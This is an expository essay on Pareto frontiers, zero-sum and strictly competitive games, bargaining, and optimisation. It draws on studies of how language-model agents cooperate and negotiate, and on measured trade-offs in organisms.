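A satisfied goal has no gradient, since nothing improves it. If the clip-maker has orders for 30 million clips and already has 30 tonnes, the condition holds with all the weight on the clip-maker, even if another 40 tonnes that the bridge-maker could use are rusting in the yard. No step helps *both* owners, but giving the bridge-maker those 40 tonnes would help it without hurting the clip-maker. The two goals are therefore not opposed, and the outcome isn't on the frontier.

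The gradient also vanishes at the top of a small hill. Two climbers roped together on top of the lower of two peaks cannot both get higher by taking a small step, yet both would rather be on the other peak. According to Hu and colleagues, every frontier point meets the gradient condition, but meeting it guarantees at least weak Pareto optimality only under further assumptions, such as goals without increasing returns. Agents who take only small steps can therefore get stuck while a large joint gain is still available.

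At a corner of the feasible set, more than one limit applies. When the bridge-maker had timber and the clip-maker had steel, the best outcome for both was 100 million clips and ten bridges. At that point, the steel limit cancels the clip-maker's gradient and the timber limit cancels the bridge-maker's. Any weights satisfy the condition, so there is no exchange rate between clips and bridges and no conflict. *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (2014) handles corners by replacing the single outward arrow with a fan of arrows, called the *normal cone*. A goal can have corners too. Someone who needs nuts and bolts in pairs gains nothing from a spare bolt, so where the numbers match, that goal has a fan of gradients instead of one.

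When things come only in whole units, checking small changes is not a reliable way to tell whether an improvement is left. If half a footbridge is worth nothing, a bridge-maker with 35 tonnes of steel builds three bridges and has 5 tonnes left over. Giving those 5 tonnes to the clip-maker would add five million clips without reducing the number of bridges, even though the owners had already shared out all the steel. The only sure test is to compare alternatives, including distant ones. Emmerich and Deutz give an example with three on-off switches and two objectives. At four of the eight settings, no flip of a single switch is a Pareto improvement, but only three of those four are on the frontier. Flipping more than one switch at once can improve on the fourth.

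### Three or more parties

With two parties at the frontier, one can gain only if the other loses, but with three, two can gain together at the third's expense. Suppose A has 40 tonnes of steel and B and C have 30 each. This is a frontier point because no change can help one party without hurting another. If A and B each take 5 tonnes from C, A's value rises from 6.32 to 6.71 and B's from 5.48 to 5.92, while C's falls from 5.48 to 4.47. A and B are opponents only if they have to leave C's share alone. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) makes the same point about gradients, that when no direction improves every objective, some directions may still improve a subset of them.

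If three parties' gradients have equal length and lie at 120 degrees to each other, they cancel exactly. Half of all small steps help one party and hurt the other two, while the other half help two parties and hurt the third. Step 4 of the argument still holds, since every gain for one party comes with a loss for another, but it doesn't determine which parties gain together and which lose.

Joint gains are also harder to find by chance when more parties have to agree. If all the gradients are at right angles, a random small step helps all three parties in a group of three one time in eight, but all ten in a group of ten only one time in 1,024. At the frontier, conflict between any two members of a large group can still be very slight. The gradients of 101 parties can cancel when the angle between each pair is between 90 and 91 degrees. Nearly a quarter of all small steps would then help both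 members of any given pair, about the same share as for two parties with unrelated goals, but no step would help all 101.

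## Opposed at the margin without being enemies overall

Two parties can disagree about every small change that would help one of them and still agree about many larger ones. When A had 64 tonnes of steel and B had 36, neither could gain without the other losing. Yet both preferred that division to the earlier one, which left half the steel unused, and both would have helped to put out a fire in the yard. Local opposition concerns only the changes available from one outcome, whereas complete enemies rank every pair of outcomes in opposite order.

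### Strictly competitive games

Game theorists call a two-player game *strictly competitive* if the players are complete enemies in this sense. The definition usually covers *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses among options at random with fixed probabilities and judges the result by the average payoff. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, require that however the players change their mixed strategies, either both average payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. They prove that every such game with a finite number of options is a zero-sum game on a different scale. For some constant *k* and some positive number *λ*, every outcome satisfies

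B's payoff = *k* − *λ* × A's payoff.

B therefore loses exactly *λ* points for each point that A gains, anywhere in the game. Being on a frontier is a much weaker condition. In the steel example, B lost far more for the same small gain to A at one end of the frontier than at the other.

The theorem would be false without mixed strategies. Suppose A picks one of two contracts for dividing the 100 tonnes while B simultaneously picks which of two clauses will apply. Each still values its steel at the square root of the number of tonnes.

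| | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| First contract | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| Second contract | A gets 8, B gets 6 | A gets 6, B gets 8 |

A and B rank the four outcomes in exactly opposite orders, but no choice of *k* and *λ* fits them all. When A's payoff falls from 10 to 8, B gains 6, but when it falls from 8 to 6, B gains only 2. If A picks the first contract and B tosses a coin between the clauses, each expects 5. Both would prefer the outcome worth 8 to A and 6 to B, so they share an interest in not gambling for the whole delivery. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) warn in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* that a game of pure opposition generally stops being one when the players can randomise. Here, the shared interest comes from diminishing returns. If A and B valued every tonne equally, a coin toss for all 100 would be worth the same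 to each as a certain 50, and the four outcomes would fit the formula.

Robert Aumann stated the theorem in a 1987 survey without proving it. Adler and colleagues point out that it would be easy to prove if the players' preferences were opposed over every possible lottery. But players who randomise separately cannot produce every lottery. For example, A and B cannot arrange an even chance of the top-left and bottom-right outcomes while ruling out the other two.

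One of their two proofs gets round this by looking for the largest exception. It rescales the payoffs so that A's gain and B's loss both run from 0 to 1. A's best outcome must be B's worst, and A's worst must be B's best, so the two numbers are equal at both extremes. If they differed anywhere else, there would be an outcome where they differed most. The players could gradually shift probability from A's worst outcome to A's best until A's average gain equalled A's gain in that outcome. B's average loss would then have to equal B's loss there too, because one payoff can't change without the other. The gap between the two averages would therefore be as large as the largest gap in the game. That is impossible, because the average gives some weight to A's best outcome, where the gap is zero.

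Khan and colleagues extend the theorem to games with infinitely many options, provided that players can mix their strategies and that average payoffs satisfy the usual conditions. Their result covers the case Roberto Raimondo proved in 2023, in which each player chooses a point on a line. They also show that the general theorem follows from the case in which each player has three options. Two outcomes with different payoffs determine a line, and by the three-option case any third outcome lies on the same line.

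### What survives a change of scale

The phrase "on a different scale" matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Adding a constant to someone's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change that person's preferences. Abram Demski illustrates this in *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* with the game matching pennies. Alice and Bob each call heads or tails. Alice wins if the calls match, and Bob wins if they differ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. If Alice's payoffs are multiplied by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins, but neither player has any reason to play differently.

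Whether the total is constant therefore depends on the numbers chosen to represent each player's utility. If it is constant, all the outcomes lie on a downward-sloping straight line when one player's utility is graphed against the other's, and they still do after rescaling. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) allows for rescaling by calling a game zero-sum if the payoffs add up to a constant once each player's have been multiplied by some positive weight. Demski calls a game "completely adversarial" if no possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other. With mixed strategies, the outcomes of such a game also lie on a downward-sloping line.

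A dispute over a fixed 100 tonnes of steel is zero-sum in steel, but whether it is zero-sum in utility depends on how much each party values each tonne. One suggestion in the comments on Demski's post was to name the resource by saying "zero sum in X". *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"*, an April 2026 forum post, similarly warns that someone can lose even when the total grows. A railway built on land seized without compensation may create far more wealth than it destroys, but the landowner still loses.

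With three or more players, even a constant total utility is little evidence of who opposes whom. Demski notes that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if one adds a third player whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. In such a game, the two farmers with the pesticide would still both gain if they both stopped spraying, and the third player would lose as much as they gained together.

### A pie that both can lose

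Suppose A and B have to agree on how to divide a pie worth 10, and each values a slice by its size. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Their payoffs without an agreement, here (0, 0), are called the *disagreement point*.

Every split that uses the whole pie is on the frontier, and A and B have opposite preferences between any two such splits. For example, A prefers (7, 3) to (3, 7) and B prefers the reverse. But both prefer either split, or any other that gives each of them something, to (0, 0). Both want to stay on the frontier, though they disagree about where. No downward-sloping line passes through (7, 3), (3, 7) and (0, 0), so by the theorem no rescaling can make the whole game zero-sum.

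Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*, found that this combination was unfamiliar even to specialists. *“Zero Sum,” Framing Games, and Pareto* retells his story of a prominent political theorist who praised the book warmly. Schelling tried to guess which of its subtler ideas had impressed him, then learned that the man had never realised a conflict could be anything but zero-sum.

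The shared interest in reaching a deal limits how hard each side should push. Suppose A has an offer of *x* and could hold out for *x* + 1, with a probability *p* that the talks collapse, leaving A with nothing. Holding out gives A more on average only if (1 − *p*)(*x* + 1) is greater than *x*, so *p* must be less than 1/(*x* + 1). With an offer of 9, A should accept a risk of no more than 10% for the extra unit. With an offer of 5 the limit is about 17%, and with an offer of 1 it is 50%. The larger the offer A already has, the less risk it should take to gain one more unit.

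The disagreement point also determines how much common ground there is. If A could get 4 alone and B could get 3, both would prefer a deal only if A's share were between 4 and 7. If they could get 6 and 5 alone, no split of the pie would satisfy both. A reader of Demski's post similarly argued that arm-wrestling for a chocolate bar is zero-sum compared with sharing the bar, positive-sum compared with neither person getting one, and negative-sum compared with each person getting one.

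Since the disagreement point affects the terms, the parties can fight over it too. In the mathematician John Nash's two-stage model of bargaining, the players first commit to what they will do if talks fail, and then make their demands. Suppose both expect to share equally whatever a deal adds to their disagreement payoffs, *a* and *b*. A's share of the pie is then 5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. A threat that would lower A's payoff by 1 and B's by 3 if talks failed changes the disagreement point to (−1, −3) and the split to (6, 4). A gains from a threat that would hurt both players, as long as it would hurt B more and A never has to carry it out. As Demski explains, the players expect the second stage to end on the frontier, so the choice of threats only moves them along it. That makes the first stage as adversarial as a zero-sum game, although the negotiation as a whole is not.

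### States that agreed to coordinate and fought over the terms

In *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991), Stephen Krasner found the same mixture of interests in international politics. Other scholars had used economics to explain *regimes*, the rules and procedures that states agree on in a particular field. They argued that poor information or weak institutions kept states from joint gains that a well-designed regime could help them capture. Krasner argued that in global communications, states mainly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that power explained the results better than regime design did.

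States have reason to agree on radio frequencies because two stations using the same frequency in the same area drown each other out. Both are better off under almost any allocation that keeps them apart. Game theorists represent such situations with a story about a couple who have forgotten whether they agreed to meet at the boxing or the opera. In GameTheory.net's dictionary entry, *Battle of the Sexes*, the husband prefers the boxing and the wife prefers the opera, but each would rather be together at the other's choice than alone at their own.

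When states cared mainly about avoiding outcomes that were bad for everyone, they had little to fight about. Krasner's examples are radio spectrum allocation before the 1970s and telecommunications before the 1980s. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much bargaining power they had. States still agreed on which outcomes to avoid, but they now disagreed about which one they preferred, and the more powerful states got rules closer to what they wanted. Every state would still have been worse off without the rules.

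The dispute over satellites shows what such terms can look like. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator, and developing countries wanted an equitable share of the available positions. According to Cahill (2001), the World Administrative Radio Conference of 1988 assigned a position to every nation and let countries with satellites already in orbit keep the positions they were using.

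No regime emerged for broadcasting or for *remote sensing*, the observation of the Earth from space. States disagreed on basic principles, power was very unequal, and in Krasner's account the stronger states did as they pleased. A state can photograph another country from orbit without that country's help. The contrast with radio frequencies suggests that a weaker party gets a say in the terms when it can spoil the result for the stronger one.

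In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay dispute how much power explains the policies states agree on. In their model, two states bargain over a policy that one wants more of and the other wants less of, and both lose something if bargaining fails. If they can bargain only over the policy, a state with better alternatives to a deal gets a policy closer to what it wants. If they can also pay each other freely, and each knows what the other would accept, they choose the policy with the greatest combined value to them, and power affects only the payment. For example, after the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies in 2008, the United States kept them and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. Such payments can make both sides better off, but the sides remain opposed over how much is paid.

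### When treating others as adversaries costs a player

Someone who keeps meeting opposition at the frontier might start to treat every encounter as zero-sum. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) ask how much that habit harms a player when joint gains are available. They model it as a fixed rule that the player follows in every game. Under *maximin*, the player picks the strategy with the best worst case. Under *minimax*, the player picks the strategy that minimises the opponent's best possible payoff. The two rules coincide in two-player zero-sum games, where both are rational. In other games, maximin is merely cautious, while minimax is hostile.

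Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare these rules with *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The table shows what the two players get in five games. The equilibrium column leaves out equilibria in which the players randomise.

| Game | Both use maximin | Both use minimax | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony: helping is best for each player whatever the other does | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
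| Stag hunt: hunting together pays best but is risky if the other stays away | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 or 2, 2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 | 2, 1 or 1, 2 |
| Chicken: each wants the other to give way, and a collision is worst | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 or 1, 4 |
| Guns and butter, with 100 units of resources each | 58.6, 58.6 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

Hostility never benefits both players. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that every equilibrium gives each player at least as much as two minimax players would get. Caution does no harm in the harmony game, because the safe choice is also the helpful one. In the stag hunt, two cautious players get 2 each and miss an outcome that would give them 4 each. In one version of the pie game, each player writes down a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. Caution doesn't help a player choose a demand there, because the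 other player might demand everything, so the worst case is zero for any demand.

In the guns and butter game, two players each divide 100 units of resources between arms and butter, then share all the butter in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each puts 50 into arms, which leaves 100 units of butter to share. A maximin player prepares for the worst case, an opponent who puts all 100 into arms. The player must then produce all the butter, and extra arms reduce that production while adding little to the player's share, so the best choice is to put about 41.4 into arms. If both players do this, they arm less than in equilibrium and each gets about 58.6 units of butter.

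The benefit depends on both players being cautious. A maximin player who meets someone spending 50 gets 49.2, slightly less than the 50 they would get by matching that spending, while the opponent gets 59.4. Two maximin players also do far worse than if they agreed not to arm, which would give them 100 each.

Maximin can also help when a game has several equilibria and the players cannot settle on one. In one of the paper's examples, the two equilibria are worth (4, 2) and (3, 5), but both players get nothing if they aim for different ones. If each player picks an equilibrium at random, they average 1.75 each, less than the 2 that maximin guarantees.

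To see how common such cases are, Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which each player has three options, ranks the nine outcomes without ties and cannot randomise. Of these, 56,000 have at least one equilibrium. In 54% of those, some equilibrium is better for both players than the maximin outcome, while the maximin outcome is better for both than every equilibrium in only 1.8%. When a game has exactly one equilibrium, maximin leads to it 73% of the time, to something worse for both players 23% of the time and to something better for both 4% of the time. The paper concludes that lower payoffs give no general reason to expect zero-sum thinking to die out. The results support that only in the sense that the habit is often harmless, because when it does affect both players, it hurts them far more often than it helps them.

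All these results assume that players want the same things as before but use a questionable rule to get them. Hargreaves Heap and Seven set aside players who care about being ahead, because that is a change in what they want. If each player values only the difference between their own payoff and the other's, every two-player game becomes zero-sum. In the pie game, such a player would rather have no deal (a difference of 0) than accept 3 while the other gets 7 (a difference of −4). An even split also gives a difference of 0, so neither player would give up anything to save the pie.

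## Whether strong optimisers reach the frontier

Step 3 of the argument assumes that optimisation is strong enough to use up the joint gains. Players who care only about being ahead can leave some of those gains unused, as the pie game showed. So can players who care only about their own results, and in some games they do worse when each of them optimises better.

### A dial for optimising power

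*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule for shifting probability between states of the world. The rule takes an initial probability and a score for each state, along with a number *k*, the optimising power. When *k* is zero, the probabilities do not change. As *k* rises, the average score never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score at or near the maximum.

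One such rule is the *Boltzmann optimiser*. If a state *x* has initial probability *p*(*x*) and score *g*(*x*), its new probability is

*p*(*x*) e^(*k g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*) e^(*k g*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over every state *y*. In words, the rule multiplies each state's initial probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of *k* times its score, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. At *k* = 1, a state that scores one point more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it, and at *k* = 3 about 20 times.

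Suppose A and B can choose from three plans. The wasteful plan scores 0 for both. The balanced plan scores 2 for A and 3 for B, and the lopsided plan scores 3 for A and 1 for B. Only the last two are on the frontier. The table shows the results for an optimiser that has A's goal and starts with all three plans equally likely.

| | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful plan | 33% | 12% | 4% | 0.01% |
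| Balanced plan | 33% | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| Lopsided plan | 33% | 55% | 71% | 95% |
| A's average score | 1.67 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| B's average score | 1.33 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.09 |

B's average rises at first, although the optimiser ignores B, because nearly all the probability that moves comes from the wasteful plan, which is bad for both goals. Once that plan has little probability left, further gains in A come from moving probability away from the balanced plan, and B's average ends up lower than at the start.

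A single optimiser with one goal therefore goes to that goal's end of the frontier. But if several plans tie for the top score, it may choose one that is needlessly bad for B, just as an optimiser that gave weight only to A's goal could let spare steel rust.

An optimiser that scores each plan by adding A's score to B's settles on the balanced plan, which has 95% of the probability at *k* = 3. This plan is a compromise on the frontier, but the choice depends on how the two scores are weighted. If A's score counted three times as much, the lopsided plan would outscore the balanced one by 10 to 9.

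The value of *k* is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling *k*. The model leaves out how an optimiser finds good states and what resources the search requires. Cross and colleagues use the model to study what happens when the score differs slightly from what people value, and conclude in favour of AI designs that deliberately limit optimisation.

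### Two strong optimisers can stop short

The result changes when A and B each control part of the outcome. The two farmers with the pesticide were in a *prisoner's dilemma*, which takes its name from a story about two suspects who must each decide, separately, whether to betray the other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
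|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other player does. If both are Boltzmann optimisers of their own payoffs, each defects with probability e^*k*/(1 + e^*k*). At *k* = 0 each defects half the time and averages 1.5. At *k* = 1 each defects 73% of the time and averages 1.27, and at *k* = 3 each defects 95% of the time and averages 1.05. As *k* grows, their average payoffs approach (1, 1), the only one of the four outcomes not on the frontier. Yet a player who optimised less while the other did not would lower their own average payoff.

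Two strong optimisers may therefore fail to reach an efficient outcome, and they can come into conflict long before the frontier. If both players are cooperating, each can gain 1 by defecting, which lowers the other's payoff by 2. Once both have defected, each has harmed the other, even though both would still be better off if they both cooperated. Optimisers can become opponents when they run out of joint gains, but competition for power may also set them against each other.

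Current AI systems behave much as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models on this game and three other social dilemmas. All six consistently defected in single-round play, whether or not they reasoned step by step before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning made models less cooperative in public goods games, where members of a group decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone.

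Changing the rules can make the same selfish optimisation lead to cooperation. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so stronger optimisation leads to (2, 2). In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, contracts of this general kind and mediators to whom players could delegate their decisions worked best. Repeating the game was much less effective when the co-players varied. Under these mechanisms, simulated selection for the models with the highest payoffs increased cooperation.

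*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared joint and separate optimisers more directly. It simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order, and tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Conflicting aims were not the only cause, since requiring agents to read their messages before placing a food order rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they can use one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with peers that have their own goals.

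Agents can miss joint gains even when they could achieve them without anyone losing out. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same model, in which each copy held different information and needed the others' to complete tasks. Sharing had no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the agents were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 79%.

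To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When every request received an automatic answer, o3 reached 95% of perfect play. When the requests were automatic but the agents still decided whether to answer, it reached 15%. o3 could use information well but did not pass enough of it on. Across the eight models, general capability had no detectable relationship with performance. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models that had been withholding information.

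### Why the frontier is hard to find

Even parties who want every joint gain may not know where the gains are. One difficulty is the number of possibilities. If one state in 1,000 scores a point more than all the others, and all start equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser needs a *k* of about 6.9 to reach it half the time. For one state in a billion, it needs a *k* of about 20.7, which is about three times as large, but someone trying states at random would need about a million times as many attempts.

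Private information is harder to overcome. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an item at a random amount between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's value. Both would gain from trading whenever the buyer's value is higher, but the buyer has a reason to understate their value and the seller has a reason to overstate theirs. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary bargaining procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade here without outside money. The best procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's value is higher by at least a quarter, and it captures 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gain.

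Even perfectly rational agents suffer this loss, so making each agent a stronger optimiser would not remove it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore treats the capture of gains from trade as a property of the buyer-seller pair, since it depends on both strategies.

The parties may also have overlooked something they could change, such as using the heat from the workshops' furnaces. The economist Robin Hanson compares policy debates to a tug of war between two positions, and suggests pulling the rope sideways. Few people resist a sideways pull, and few have considered moves in that direction, so improvements are easier to find there. The two villages, for instance, may have argued about where to put their well without discussing how deep to dig, and a deeper well might give both cleaner water.

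But an extra dimension doesn't always reveal a joint gain. The villages can adjust the well's depth, so considering it adds new outcomes and may show that they were not at the frontier. A village might also value shade for the animals at the well. Considering shade adds a goal without adding outcomes, and a move that seemed to benefit both villages may turn out to reduce that shade. Fewer changes then count as joint gains, just as adding parties lengthened the list of undominated options.

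Since nobody can list every dimension, the parties can only tell whether they have run out of the joint gains they know about. Running out of those can be enough to start a dispute, even if they have missed others. Psychologists have found that human negotiators often assume a conflict on issues where both sides want the same thing, a mistake known as *incompatibility bias*.

### What negotiating agents leave unclaimed

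When researchers write both sides' preferences, they can work out the best possible deals and measure how close agents come to the frontier. Four studies from 2026 do this with language models, each given only its own side's preferences or private information.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes negotiations in which two copies of the same model settle the salary, start date, location and other terms of a job offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a wholesale contract between a seller and a buyer, where only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes 160 tasks involving shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats, in which the parties bargain over price and other terms, such as delivery speed or length of lease. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 160 negotiations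 about jobs and supply contracts, each with five issues to settle.

| Study | Average share of the greatest joint value |
|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | 91% for the baseline models, 96% for the mid-tier and 99% for the flagships |
| Zhu and colleagues | From 75% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 96% (GPT-5); 87% for pairs of business students |
| Li and colleagues | About 80% |
| Liu and colleagues | From 57% (InternVL3-38B) to 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |

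The agents came closest to the frontier in the wholesale negotiations, where only the quantity affects the joint gain and the payment just divides it. Liang and Xu also gave them the formulas for their payoffs. But the models took about three rounds to agree, while rational agents would in theory need 1.25 on average. When each extra round shrank the value of a deal, the models kept 66% of the greatest joint gain, compared with 96% in theory. The flagship models made the best contracts but took the longest, so by this measure they did no better than the baseline models.

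A high share of the joint value can also be less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues compared their agents with a random choice among all the packages that both sides would accept. The random choice lost 24% of the joint value, and the agents lost 20.5%. The agents reached the frontier in 0.7% of their deals, while the random choice would reach it 1.1% of the time. Both sides always wanted the same option on one of the five issues, but the agents failed to choose it in 77% of deals.

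Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to agents' assumptions about each other. They had a model assess a negotiator from the same transcript twice, changing only the model's own preferences. The model identified the negotiator's top priority 67% of the time when their preferences matched but only 52% of the time when they were reversed, because it was partly reading its own priorities into the other side. Allowing deception made little difference. The agents lost 19.5% of the joint value when told to be honest about their priorities and 21.6% when allowed to misrepresent them.

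Counting only deals exactly on the frontier is a strict test, because a deal can miss it by a trivial amount. Liu and colleagues used a looser test that accepts any deal within about 5% of the greatest joint gain. Even by this test, only 21% of the deals made by the most successful model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed, and many of those were lopsided. The models nearly always reached some agreement, usually within seven rounds, so they were not running out of time.

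Stronger models usually captured more of the available joint gain. In the job negotiation, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did better than the business students, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%. Zhu and colleagues then added software that prompted each model to track the other side's preferences and plan its next move. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90% and Grok-3 from 85% to 96%, but made little difference to GPT-5. Some models could therefore find more of the gain than they had at first. An agent can also be good at claiming value without being good at creating it. Without the extra software, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of 13 models for the share it won against other models in a similar job negotiation.

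In these results, current agents get close to the frontier in simple bargains but remain well inside it in many complicated ones. Developers have since released stronger models than those in the table, so the figures may understate what the best agents can do now.

An agent that acts for someone else also has to know what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Claude agents then traded the books on their behalf. When the agents ranked books in pairs, they agreed with their users 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their users, not because they traded badly. Two agents can therefore reach a deal that they can't improve for both sides by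 their own rankings, even though another deal would be much better for both of the people they represent.

Further optimising one side may do little to close the gap to the frontier. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), sellers were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In the two largest models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, the buyer's loss equalled 88% and 93% of the seller's gain, and the joint gain did not detectably change. With a learning rate three times as high, which makes each adjustment to the model larger, the buyer's loss was only about half of the seller's gain, and the joint gain rose. These results show that the slower learners had missed an available joint gain.

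## Trade-offs measured in organisms and in machine learning

If the argument is right, trade-offs should be common in anything that has been strongly optimised for a long time. Organisms and language models both offer a test, because natural selection has shaped organisms for billions of years and researchers now train language models for several rewards at once. Scientists find trade-offs in both, but they also find many pairs of objectives that rise together. Some of those pairs have no trade-off, while others have one that doesn't show up in the data.

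### How unequal budgets hide a trade-off

A bird can turn food into eggs or use it to maintain its own body. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis in which studies of individuals often found little or no evidence of such trade-offs between reproduction and survival. A second meta-analysis found none at the genetic level, where survival correlated positively with other life-history traits.

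The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong showed in 1986 how this can happen even when the trade-off is real. In their model, an animal acquires an amount *A* of a resource and gives a fraction *b* to one trait, leaving (1 − *b*)*A* for another. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* uses the model's common name, the Y-model, which suits a single supply that branches into two uses. The traits always compete within each animal, but the pattern across animals depends on whether the animals differ more in how much they acquire or in how they divide it.

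Take two populations of four birds. In the first, a bird gathers either 60 or 140 units of food and gives 45% or 55% of it to eggs. In the second, a bird gathers 90 or 110 units and gives 30% or 70% to eggs. The amounts that go into eggs are the same in both populations:

| Food for eggs | Food for upkeep, first population | Food for upkeep, second population |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 33 | 63 |
| 33 | 27 | 77 |
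| 63 | 77 | 27 |
| 77 | 63 | 33 |
| Correlation with eggs | +0.86 | −0.88 |

The two amounts are positively correlated exactly when their total varies more from bird to bird than their difference does. In the first population, the standard deviation is 40 for the total and about 11 for the difference. In the second, it is 10 for the total and about 40 for the difference.

Every bird in the table is on its own frontier, but the birds in the first population differ mainly in the size of their budgets. The workshops' output had a correlation of +1 for the same reason when the owners evenly split deliveries that varied in size.

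The model could be used to explain away almost any missing trade-off, so biologists need a way to test it. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* notes that the problem is usually smaller in comparisons between species, which average over many individuals, but argues that only experiments could reveal these trade-offs unequivocally. For instance, an experimenter could give some birds extra chicks to raise on the same amount of food and see whether they die sooner. The same paper describes careful comparisons of closely related species that found no relationship between immune function and the pace of life, so the trade-off may sometimes be absent or too weak to matter.

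### Beaks, wings and triangles

Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, looked for trade-offs in the pattern of body forms across species. They treated each species as a point in a space with one axis per trait. They assumed that each task has one best body form, its *archetype*, and that performance falls with distance from it. With two tasks, natural selection should leave only forms on the straight line between the archetypes, just as the best sites for the well lay on the line between the two villages. With three tasks, the surviving forms should fill a triangle, with specialists near the corners and generalists in the middle.

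Shoval and colleagues found that five measurements of the beaks and bodies of Darwin's ground finches fell almost entirely within a triangle on a plane. The species nearest the corners were the cactus finch, which probes for insects and nectar; the large ground finch, which crushes big, hard seeds; and the small ground finch, which eats small, soft ones. The researchers also found triangles in measurements of leaf-cutter ants and bat wings. The relative sizes of the molar teeth of 29 rodent species lay roughly along a line, with plant-eaters at one end and meat-eaters at the other.

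The bacterium *E. coli* was the closest match to the workshops sharing steel, because a cell can make only so much protein at once. As the bacteria stopped growing, the activity of their genes moved along a line from growth towards surviving stress. However, Shoval and colleagues measured each gene's share of the total activity. Shares add up to 100%, so a rise in one group had to come with a fall elsewhere, whatever limits the cell faced, though that alone doesn't explain why some 200 genes followed a single line.

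To test whether chance could produce the triangles, Shoval and colleagues shuffled each trait's values among the data points 10,000 times. The shuffled finch and ant data fit a triangle as well as the real data less than once in 10,000 tries, and the shuffled bat data did so less than three times in 100. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space"*, objected that this shuffling treats the data points as independent. Related species resemble each other, so the descendants of three ancestors with different bodies can form three clusters that look like a triangle. Shoval's group replied in *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality"* (2013) that its predictions held in tests designed to remove this problem.

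Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, tested the software that the group later built for such analyses. They simulated traits that drifted at random, without adaptation, along family trees of 100 species. The software reported a significant Pareto front in 75 of 100 simulations, but in none when all the species were equally distant relatives. They also warned that the software leaves users many arbitrary choices, so someone who tries enough of them is likely to find a triangle.

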